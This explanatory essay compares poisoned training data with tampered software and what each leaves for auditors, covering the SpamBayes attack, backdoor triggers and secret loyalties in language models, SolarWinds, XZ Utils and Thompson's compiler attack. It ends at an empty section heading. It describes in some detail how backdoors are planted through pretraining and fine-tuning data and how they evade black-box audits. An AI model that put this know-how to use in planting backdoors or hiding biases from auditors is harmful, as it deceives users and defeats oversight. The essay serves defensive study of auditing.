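# Why poisoned training data leaves fewer traces than tampered software, and what that means for auditing learned systems

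## Written code and trained models

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the resulting system behaves as the attacker wants. In software tampering, which is an older practice, the attacker changes a program's instructions. Both attacks can make a computer system serve someone other than its owner, but they leave different evidence, which matters to anyone who has to check the system before relying on it.

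Email spam filters make the contrast easy to see, because programmers have built them both ways.

### Two spam filters

SpamAssassin is an open-source filter that relies heavily on explicit rules. In *Writing and Testing New Rules*, a guide for people who run the program, Kettler gives a toy example of a rule that adds 0.1 to the spam score of any message whose body contains the word "test". The rule takes up three lines of a text file, one each for the pattern, the score and a description in English. A dishonest administrator could block a competitor's mail by adding a rule that gives a high score to messages containing the competitor's name, but anyone who opened the file could read that rule, and deleting it would undo the change completely.

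The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind before giving up on them. The early rules worked well, according to *A Plan for Spam* (Graham 2002). Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the good mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail. So Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones, had a program count how often each word occurred in each group, and turned the counts into a probability that a message containing the word was spam. Although nobody had written a rule about red text, the results showed that the string "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

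SpamBayes, a later filter, used a refined version of the same idea. Its raw score for a word *w* is

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

where *s* is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and *h* is the share of the legitimate messages that do. SpamBayes then smooths these scores and combines the most telling ones into a verdict on the whole message.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed how to attack a spam filter without touching its code. Their attacker could write the body of an email but not its header, and every attack email entered the training set correctly labeled as spam. The attacker filled these emails with ordinary words. A word that appears in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 45 of 5,000 good ones has a raw spam score of 0.10. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises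 its score to 0.70. When the attack emails contain an entire dictionary, legitimate mail starts to look like spam. In the experiments, adding 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it.

Comparing the attacked copy of SpamBayes with the official release would show identical code. The attack changed tens of thousands of entries in the table of word scores, all of which the software calculated correctly from the mail it received. To repair the filter, the owner has to find and remove the attack emails and then recalculate the scores, because there is no malicious line of code to delete.

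The code contained no trace of the attack, but a quick check of message lengths would have exposed it. In one version, 204 attack emails, about 2% of the messages, added roughly 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail contained.

The two designs are also less distinct than they look. Kettler's guide mentions that SpamAssassin's developers set the scores of the standard rules with a genetic algorithm, an automated search for values that work well, so the rule-based filter also contains numbers that no person chose. SpamBayes's table is fairly legible because each score belongs to a word, which is not true of the numbers in a modern language model.

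### Weights, activations and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Its *weights* are the numbers, set by training and fixed afterward, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Its *activations* are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input, and they differ with every input. Neither the weights nor the activations come with labels that explain what they represent.

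The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. No team of people can read that much. *Post-training* covers the later stages that shape the pretrained model into a product. These include *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset such as example answers written by people, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of output that people prefer. All of these stages can adjust the same weights, so the finished model doesn't store each dataset's contribution separately.

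NIST defines *data poisoning* as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Often the aim is to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a certain input feature or condition, the *trigger*, is present. In NIST's example from computer vision, a square of white pixels makes a poisoned model assign whatever label the attacker chose. In a language model, the trigger might be an odd phrase or something looser, like signs that a piece of code belongs to a government agency. The attack on SpamBayes had no trigger, and its victims would have noticed it within days. Typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

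### The claim about fingerprints

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that an adversary with access to training datasets can insert examples that bias a model's outputs "while leaving no obvious fingerprints in the final system". Security tools can flag a change to code, but poisoned data is hard to uncover because it becomes part of what the model has learned.

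This claim is narrower than it sounds. It covers only "obvious" fingerprints in "the final system", so there may be traces that take work to find, or traces in the materials and process used to make the system. The claim is also in some tension with a later part of the report. It concerns examples that *systematically* bias outputs, yet a few pages later Banerjee and Aarne call systematic ideological bias straightforward to detect, because evaluators can repeatedly ask a model about politically sensitive topics. The claim therefore fits backdoors better than it fits a constant slant.

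Whether poisoning leaves fewer traces than tampering therefore depends on where someone looks. There are four places to consider:

- the training data, which contain the poisoned examples themselves, provided that someone kept the data and can tell those examples from the rest
- the model's behaviour, meaning outputs that clean training would not have produced, if the tester hits on an input that brings them out
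- the weights and activations, where the planted behaviour must have some physical basis, whether or not anyone can recognise it
- the records of how the model was made, such as the source and date of each document, the log of each training run, and hashes (short digital fingerprints of files that change if any part of the file changes)

An attack can be nearly invisible in one of these places and fairly conspicuous in another. For example, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, to carry a *secret loyalty*, which is a planted, undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. The models encouraged users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already showed extreme views pointing that way. The three main models did this in about 70%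 of test conversations that met the condition. Auditors who could only converse with the models or prompt them for text, and who did not know which politician to ask about, detected the loyalty in 0% of attempts with each of five standard techniques, even when they knew the condition that triggered it.

Inspecting the training data revealed more than the conversational audits, which had produced no hits. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones and had another language model rate how worrying each conversation looked in random samples of 100. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. With about 3% poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These counts are tiny, and the rating model evidently missed many poisoned conversations, since a sample of 100 at the higher fraction should contain about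 a dozen. But one hit is enough to start an investigation.

The log of a poisoned training run can be accurate in every detail and show nothing irregular, because the developer did collect the poisoned web pages and train on them. The log becomes useful once somebody suspects a document and wants to trace its source.

### Who can reach the training data

The largest group of potential attackers is everyone who can publish on the web. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on. The text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. Attackers who rely on publishing cannot choose which pages a developer collects or which of those survive filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

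Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites would reach a training set. To avoid defacing live sites, they replaced real comments with planted ones in stored pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train on. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates give an attempt on a randomly chosen page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training set. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough, so an attacker could make up for the low odds by planting many comments. The estimate rests on a single openly published filtering pipeline, and it may be too high if many sites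 block automated posting. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they did not work at all because their text never reaches the plain-text version that developers train on.

Some outsiders can improve their odds of getting poisoned data into a training set. Certain datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. That attacker knows in advance that the page is in the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne add that if a developer trains on user feedback, chatbot users can also have some influence after release by provoking bad answers and then rewarding them with a "thumbs up".

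Data suppliers have far more control over training data than someone who posts a blog comment. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, who write both the question and the approved answer, though the developer still decides how much of the material to use and what to mix it with. Suppliers can also be targets. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach in the spring of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The stated concern was that company and user data might have been exposed, not that training data had been altered, but the breach shows that intruders can get inside a firm of this kind.

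Insiders at the developer can read the filtering code and write examples designed to pass it. Most post-training data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne think that poisoning it generally takes an insider. They also suspect, though they offer no measurements, that companies vet this data less strictly than text from the open web. But insiders risk being identified through access logs and prosecuted.

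Intruders who break into a developer's network can gain much the same access, and they need not alter anything there. *AI Integrity* opens with a fictional scenario in which foreign operatives steal engineers' credentials, use them only to study the data filters, and then plant poisoned files in public code repositories for the company to collect. The company's security logs might show the break-in, but the dataset would contain no unauthorised change, since the company gathered every file in the normal way.

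All of these attackers choose the training examples but can't directly control what the model learns from them, a limitation that someone editing a line of code doesn't face. Lamerton and Roger saw this limitation when they trained one model only on examples of the loyalty, without counterexamples showing when to hold back. By their automated count, the model favoured the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations, although they think the true figure is closer to 13.

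### Replacing or editing a finished model

Data poisoning is easy to confuse with two attacks that act on the weights directly. In a model swap, the attacker trains a malicious model elsewhere and replaces the genuine file with it. In a direct edit, the attacker changes some of the weights in the genuine file. NIST groups such attacks under *model poisoning*, where the adversary controls the model itself and not just the data.

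Banerjee and Aarne consider direct edits relatively easy to catch. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise causes a sudden jump in the model's error compared with the copies that developers save during training. Both of their examples are crude, though. They damage a model, and a careful edit meant to plant a backdoor need not leave either mark. A hash is the more general check. If the developer recorded the hash of the approved weights, then a swapped or edited file will fail to match it, however subtle the change. (During training this does not work so well, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed file to compare against.)

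The same check does not detect data poisoning. The developer trains the model on poisoned data, approves it, and computes the hash from weights that already contain the planted behaviour. Every later copy therefore matches the hash, and a company that verifies its download still gets the backdoor. If an attacker swaps or edits the model file, a genuine version exists for comparison, but a poisoned model may have no clean version. To make one, the developer would have to retrain the model without the poisoned examples, which requires knowing which examples those were.

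## What tampering with ordinary software leaves behind

People who investigate tampered software can usually compare it with a clean version. Programmers write software as *source code*, text that people can read, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into a *binary*, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Most development teams keep every old version of their source code, and anyone who has the source can compile it again. Much of the investigator's work is therefore finding where two versions differ.

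### Finding the altered lines

The dishonest administrator who adds a SpamAssassin rule to block a competitor's mail leaves a record if the company keeps its rules in a version control system such as Git. An investigator can run a *diff*, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a file, and see the rule as a few added lines. Git also keeps a history of *commits*, or saved changes, each with a date, a name and a description. The history shows when the rule was added and under whose name, although an intruder may have been using that person's account. A developer can remove the rule by reversing that one commit, without changing anything else.

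Users can check a file that nobody can comfortably read by comparing its hash with the one the publisher posted. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the file with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly those bytes. Neither check helps if the file was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

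Sometimes there is no clean version, or nobody knows which version is clean. *Static analysis*, which examines a program without running it, can still help. A tool might search for byte sequences from known malware, list the places where the program opens a network connection, or trace whether outside input can reach a sensitive operation. These tools rely on assumptions about what malicious code looks like, and attackers can write code that doesn't fit those assumptions.

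Software can also be tampered with between the source code, which people review, and the binary, which they run. Developers can make this detectable with a *reproducible build*. They remove anything that makes the output vary, such as the time of compilation, so that the same source always produces the same binary. Independent parties then compile the source on their own machines and compare the results bit for bit. If one build machine has inserted extra code, its binary won't match the others.

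### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a suite of network management tools that many Fortune 500 companies and much of the US federal government used. Intruders first got into the company's development environment on September 4, 2019, according to a company timeline reported by Krebs on Security (2021). Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* describes evidence that by October 2019 they were adding empty classes (containers for code) to Orion to test whether they could insert code.

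The intruders then installed a program on the build server, which CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* takes apart in detail. Sunspot checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. When it was, Sunspot did the following:

1. It computed the hash of one source file and went ahead only if the file was the version it expected, probably because a mismatch could have broken the build and alerted the developers.
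2. It saved a copy of that file and put a malicious version in its place.
3. It waited for the build to finish.
4. It restored the original file and deleted the copy.

The malicious version even switched off compiler warnings around the new lines, so that they would not appear in the build logs.

This defeated most of the standard checks. A developer who compared source files before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed its software after compiling it, so the backdoored file had a valid signature. According to the *Malware Analysis Report* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the legitimate SolarWinds installer put the file on customers' machines. The backdoor, called Sunburst, also avoided people who might examine it. It did nothing until the file was about two weeks old, and it shut down if it found security tools running or the machine seemed to belong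 to a test network or to SolarWinds itself.

Pearce's *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* records that customers began receiving the file in March 2020. The security company FireEye disclosed the attack on December 13, about nine months later, in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

Once analysts knew which file to look at, Microsoft took only days to trace the backdoor to a small change in one method (a named block of code) and one added class, almost 4,000 lines of code in all. The altered method started the backdoor in parallel and then continued its normal work. The analysis was easier because Orion's binaries keep enough structure for a *decompiler* to turn them back into readable code. CrowdStrike printed a piece of the injected source next to the decompiled version, and the two are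 nearly the same line for line.

A reproducible build would probably have exposed the swap much earlier, because a second machine without Sunspot would have compiled the original source file and produced a different binary. But Orion's source is private, so that machine would have had to belong to SolarWinds or to someone the company trusted, and intruders who had reached one build server might have reached another.

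Static analysis might also have helped, although the evidence is weak. In *Stellar Performances*, CrowdStrike describes running Sunspot through a machine-learning detector that it had shipped about five months before the attackers apparently built the file. The detector flagged the file with high confidence. But CrowdStrike was evaluating its own product after the fact, and Sunspot was the tool on the build server, not the backdoor that customers received. CrowdStrike also warns against relying on static analysis alone for attacks this sophisticated.

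### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is an open-source package of compression tools. In early 2024, two of its official releases contained a backdoor aimed at OpenSSH, the program that most Linux servers use for remote logins. OpenSSH does not use XZ's compression library directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to work with another component that loads the library.

The attacker split the backdoor into two parts. Most of the code sat in the public repository, compressed and disguised as test data in two files. Comparing versions of such files line by line doesn't help, because their contents look like noise with or without hidden code. The other part was a line in a build script that triggered the unpacking of the hidden code. This line appeared only in the *release archives*, the packaged downloads that distributions build from, so software built from them contained the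 backdoor. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) pointed out that someone reading the repository would see nothing wrong.

The engineer Andres Freund found the xz backdoor because logins had become slow. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. A memory-checking tool had also been producing odd errors. Freund, who claims no expertise in security research or reverse engineering, applied version comparison to the running program. He recorded the processor's path through the program with the backdoor active and with it inactive, and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged.

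The build script added the backdoor only when building a Debian or RPM package on one type of processor with particular compiler tools. Freund thought the package requirement was probably there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The backdoor also stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools. Even so, in his report of March 29, about five weeks after the first bad release, Freund identified the line in the build script, the two test files and the commit that had added them. He also listed later commits in which the attacker had tried to fix crashes caused by the backdoor.

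None of the standard checks had detected the tampering. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line, but archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so such a difference looks normal. Signatures did not help either. Liguori (2024), replying to Freund on the same security mailing list, observed that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key.

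Removing the backdoor was harder than it first looked. Less than half an hour after Freund wrote the report, Gaynor (2024) asked whether people should go back to a release before 5.6.0, the first one known to contain the backdoor. Liguori answered that the older archives on the project's site were not safe either, since someone with the signing key could have altered and re-signed them. The objection is fair, because a "clean version" can be trusted only as far as there is reason to believe it is clean. The commit history was more reliable evidence. GitHub soon disabled the project's repository, but Patrakov (2024) found a surviving copy elsewhere and reposted the links to the malicious commits. Git names each commit by a hash of its contents and history, so a given hash identifies the same change in any copy.

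Freund didn't yet know exactly what the injected code checked for during a login when he recommended upgrading vulnerable systems, and nobody needed to know this to remove the code.

### Thompson's compiler attack

In both cases, a careful reader with the right files could have found the malicious code in readable form. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attack that leaves the source code clean. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) retells it and credits the idea to Karger and Schell, who described it a decade before Thompson in a security evaluation for the US Air Force.

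The attack works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use the old version to build the new one. Thompson altered a C compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and added both alterations to the result whenever it compiled a compiler. After building this compiler, Thompson could delete the alterations from the source code, because the binary would add them to any compiler it built. When Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, he also corrupted the tool that displays a binary's instructions to hide the alterations, and the group never noticed them.

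Ordinary reproducible builds don't catch this. If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, everyone gets the same corrupted binary, and all the hashes match.

Wheeler worked out a test called *diverse double-compiling*, building on a suggestion that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It needs a second compiler that was not built from the suspect one. Call the suspect compiler's binary *A*, its source code *s*, and the second compiler *T*, and write *c*(*s*, *X*) for the binary that comes out when compiler *X* compiles *s*. The procedure is:

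1. Compile *s* with *A*, and check that the result is identical to *A*. This is a control. If the compiler can't reproduce itself, a mismatch later on means little.
2. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *c*(*s*, *T*), will not look like *A*, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But it should behave the way the source specifies.
3. Use that new binary to compile *s* again.
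4. Compare the final result with *A*, bit for bit.

The suspect compiler passes if

$$c\bigl(s,\; c(s, T)\bigr) = A$$

The suspect binary never runs in steps 2 and 3, so malicious code inside it cannot copy itself into the result. If *A* contains something its source does not account for, the final binary will lack it and the two files will differ.

The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as it does not contain a matching attack on this particular compiler. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to beat the test. Wheeler suggests making that harder by picking a second compiler older than the suspect one, or by running the test on a different kind of machine. Passing is therefore "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one", and further tests with other compilers make the case stronger.

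Wheeler tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger gcc as the second compiler. The first attempt produced a mismatch even though there was no attack. One cause was a bug in how tcc handled certain 8-bit numbers. The other was that tcc wrote two unused bytes of leftover memory into its output when it stored a particular kind of zero. After Wheeler fixed both, the files matched exactly. Because the test detects differences as small as two unused bytes, it will produce false alarms, but an attacker would struggle to get anything past it.

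The method shows only that the binary matches the source. If someone has put malicious code in the source, the binary will contain it too and the two will match, so a person still has to read the source.

### Rice's theorem and the new proofs

No program can do all of that reading perfectly. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

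No program can perfectly detect whether other programs leak a password. If one could, we could take any program *P* and write a new program that runs *P* in isolation, then leaks the password if *P* finishes. The detector would flag the new program if and only if *P* finishes, so it could tell whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but it allows tools that sometimes give no verdict, and proofs about particular programs. The main obstacle to checking a language model is the number of possible prompts, rather than the theorem. A model performs a limited number of calculations to produce each token, so in principle a tester could try every prompt up to a given length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens.

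*Formal verification* of ordinary software means writing down a property that a program should have, called a specification, and proving mathematically that the program has it. Historically this took years of expert effort, but proofs about particular programs became much easier to produce in 2026. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody has to trust the AI because, as Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains, a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof.

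The proofs cover only some of the behavior of the 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the team started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many generated inputs to try to crash it. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The result holds for a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, and the libraries may have other bugs.

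Other proofs cover more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of the code library behind the Signal messaging protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that a reader has to trust.

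Both projects proved properties of machine code, not just source code. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a proof at this level does not rely on the compiler having no bugs. By the same logic, it should protect against Thompson's attack, at least for the properties it covers, because anything a corrupted compiler inserted is part of the code being verified.

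But a proof excludes only what its specification forbids, a point Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make in *The proof is in the spec* to temper some of the excitement about proofs. Sunburst's designers took care not to disrupt Orion, so a proof that Orion never crashes could have been valid even with the backdoor inside. A proof about logins would have been more useful against the XZ attack, but only if it had covered the compression library as well as the login program. The software that a verified program relies on can also have flaws. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof.

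With a language model, the difficulty would start with the specification. "Exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes" is fairly easy to express mathematically, but it is hard to see how to do the same for "does not secretly favour anyone".

### Removing what investigators find

Judged only by how well attacks stay hidden, tampered software does not obviously leave more traces than poisoned data. Sunburst went undetected for about nine months after it shipped, and Thompson's colleagues never found the compiler attack. If the XZ backdoor had been half a second faster, it might have spread much further. Investigators probably also miss more attacks than one would guess from the public cases, which are mostly the ones that somebody caught.

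The difference is clearer once someone suspects tampering. Investigators could point to one altered method and one added class in SolarWinds, and to one script line and two disguised files in XZ. Developers could remove these and leave the rest of the program unchanged. A poisoned model usually has no such part to remove, and comparing two versions byte by byte mostly shows that their weights differ.

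Even in software, removing exactly the code an attacker added may not undo the damage. Deleting Sunburst from Orion did not remove intruders who had already used it to get into a customer's network. SecurityWeek reported that a few hundred customers received further attack tools, and Microsoft advised treating every account used on an affected machine as compromised. A corrupted compiler is harder to clean up after, because the developers may have to rebuild every program it compiled.

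### Malicious code in model files

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. Many developers share models in formats based on *pickle*, the standard way of saving objects in the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call functions that run commands on the computer. An attacker can add such a call to a genuine model file without changing the model's weights. The command runs when someone loads the file, and the model then works as usual.

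Since this is code, the methods for finding tampered software apply to it. A scanner can read the instructions without running them and flag any call that loading a model shouldn't require, such as one that opens a command line. Like other static analysis, this can miss a well-disguised call. A format such as safetensors is safer because it stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading the file doesn't run any instructions from it.

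Converting a model to safetensors removes all malicious code from the file but leaves every weight unchanged, including any shaped by poisoned data. The Qwen models that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour one politician would pass a scan for malicious code, because the bias is in their weights, which the scan doesn't check.

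## How poisoned examples become a model's behaviour

A training program, not a person, sets a model's weights. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them many thousands of times, each time so that the model's outputs fit a few of the training examples slightly better. It uses the same arithmetic for poisoned examples as for all the others.

### The update rule

Training needs a *loss*, a number that is large when the model's output is far from what an example calls for. In pretraining, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. *Gradient descent* moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

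$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla \ell_i(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the full set of weights after $t$ updates, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move.

The training program adds a poisoned example's gradient to those of the other examples in the batch, uses the total to update the weights, and then discards it. The model file holds only the new weights, and nobody can recover the separate gradients from them, just as nobody can tell from a bank balance which deposits produced it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on batches of about 786,000 tokens, so a run of nearly 100 billion tokens took roughly 120,000 updates. A developer who had kept the right batch and a copy of the weights from just before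 it could recalculate the poisoned example's gradient, but would have to know which of the 120,000 updates to look at.

Comparing source code line by line works because an edit leaves the other lines unchanged. In training, once a poisoned example changes the weights, the program calculates every later gradient from the changed weights, so small differences spread. If a developer retrained a model without the poisoned examples and compared the two models' weight files byte by byte, most of the weights would probably differ, and the comparison would not show which differences produce the backdoor.

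Further clean training similarly makes the poison's effect harder to isolate. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their models after pretraining, the program could adjust every weight, although some changes may have been too small for the file's number format to record. Many developers instead use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. An investigator who has the added weights knows that any poison in the fine-tuning data acted through them, but clean examples will have shaped those weights too.

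### A backdoor in a single weight

A very small model shows the process without these complications. Imagine a bank that uses two inputs to decide whether to approve a payment. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the payment looks legitimate and −1 if it looks fraudulent. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the payment reference contains a certain odd code and 0 if it doesn't. The model is a *logistic classifier*, which adds up its weighted inputs into a score called a *logit* and converts that into a probability of approval:

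$$p = \sigma(4x_1 + w_2x_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first weight stays at 4, and $w_2$ starts at 0. No genuine payment contains the code, so $x_2$ is 0 in all the clean data. An attacker adds some payments that look fraudulent ($x_1 = -1$), contain the code ($x_2 = 1$), and carry the label "approve" ($y = 1$).

With the usual loss for this kind of classifier, the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is $(p - y)x_2$. For a clean example this is always zero, because $x_2$ is zero. Only the poisoned examples move $w_2$. If they make up a share $f$ of the training data, each update is on average

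$$w_2 \leftarrow w_2 + \eta f\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(w_2 - 4)\bigr)$$

The quantity in brackets is always positive, so $w_2$ can only rise. It rises quickly at first, when the model gives the poisoned payments almost no chance of approval, and slows down as their probability gets close to 1. With a learning rate of 1 and 1% of the data poisoned, training goes roughly like this:

| $w_2$ | Updates so far | Looks fraudulent, has the code | Looks fraudulent, no code | Looks legitimate, no code |
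|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 210 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 6 | 1,340 | 0.881 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 6,260 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

When $w_2$ reaches 8, the model is as confident about a suspicious payment with the code as it is about a legitimate one. Clean inputs still score exactly what they did before, so testing any number of genuine payments would find nothing wrong. Reading the weights would work much better, because $w_2$ has a single meaning. Anyone who noticed a weight of 8 on an obscure code could question it, and setting it back to 0 would remove the backdoor completely.

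Something similar holds for linear models in general. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that if the clean data never vary in the direction of the poison, a poisoned linear model gives the same outputs as a clean one on every clean input. They also proved that one poisoned example can be enough, even if the attacker has never seen the training data and knows only general facts such as its size and range. Their proofs for classifiers use a different loss from the one above. They also rely on making the poisoned example numerically large, and in the worst case it must grow with the training set. An example that extreme might be easy to spot, although much smaller ones worked in their experiments. Peinemann and colleagues deliberately leave the question of detection aside. The theorem is not much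 of a guide to language models, because a sentence can't be scaled up in this way.

Researchers have been planting backdoors in image classifiers since BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues, and the basic method has changed little. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, which they credit to BadNets, in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of some images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled those images 7. After training, the network read almost any 0 to 4 with the patch as a 7. The patch has the same role as $x_2$, but this network has no single weight for it.

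### When many weights share the change

A small change to the bank's classifier makes the backdoor hard to read. Suppose the odd code no longer has its own input and instead appears as a faint pattern across 1,000 inputs, each with a strength of about 0.03. Gradient descent then spreads the learning over 1,000 weights, which together add 8 to the logit if each rises by only about 0.25. If the same inputs also carry information about ordinary payments, clean examples will move the same weights up and down by similar amounts. No weight then stands out, and setting any one of them to zero would barely weaken the backdoor while slightly damaging the model's normal work.

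Language models are closer to this second version. The largest model that Hu and colleagues trained has 4 billion weights and represents each token as 2,560 activations at each of its 36 layers. The words in a trigger may also be common in clean text, as parts of a file path would be, so training on clean documents adjusts many of the weights that process them. Someone who knows the trigger can compare the model's activations with and without it, but an auditor usually doesn't know the trigger.

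Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give an idealised formula for how the weights shift. If $\theta_0$ is the best set of weights for the clean data and a small share $\varepsilon$ of the training data is poisoned, the new weights $\theta_\varepsilon$ satisfy

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g$$

The vector $g$ is the difference between the average gradient on poisoned data and the average gradient on clean data. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss on clean data curves as the weights move, including how changing one weight alters the best value for another. Because of these cross-effects, multiplying $g$ by $H^{-1}$ generally gives a change in many weights, even when $g$ involves only a few.

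The formula assumes that the clean data determine every weight. The bank's original classifier breaks this assumption because its clean data contain no information about $w_2$. Given enough updates, even a tiny share of poison can push that weight to 8 or higher. Large models probably fall between these two cases. The same assumptions imply that quality on clean text worsens in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. When Halder and colleagues trained real language models, the exponent was not a whole number, so the formula is at best a rough guide to how such models behave.

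### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to find out how the amount of poison required grows with model size. They tried to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, partly because they could measure this behaviour straight after pretraining. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, by more than 50.

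With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

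The bank's classifier illustrates one reason why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their percentage. Each poisoned payment raises $w_2$ by an amount that depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the current value of $w_2$, while even a million clean payments would leave it unchanged. A backdoor triggered by a phrase that almost never occurs in clean text may be fairly similar, although training on clean text can still disturb weights that the backdoor relies on.

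A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker would usually want something more specific. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

### Surviving clean post-training

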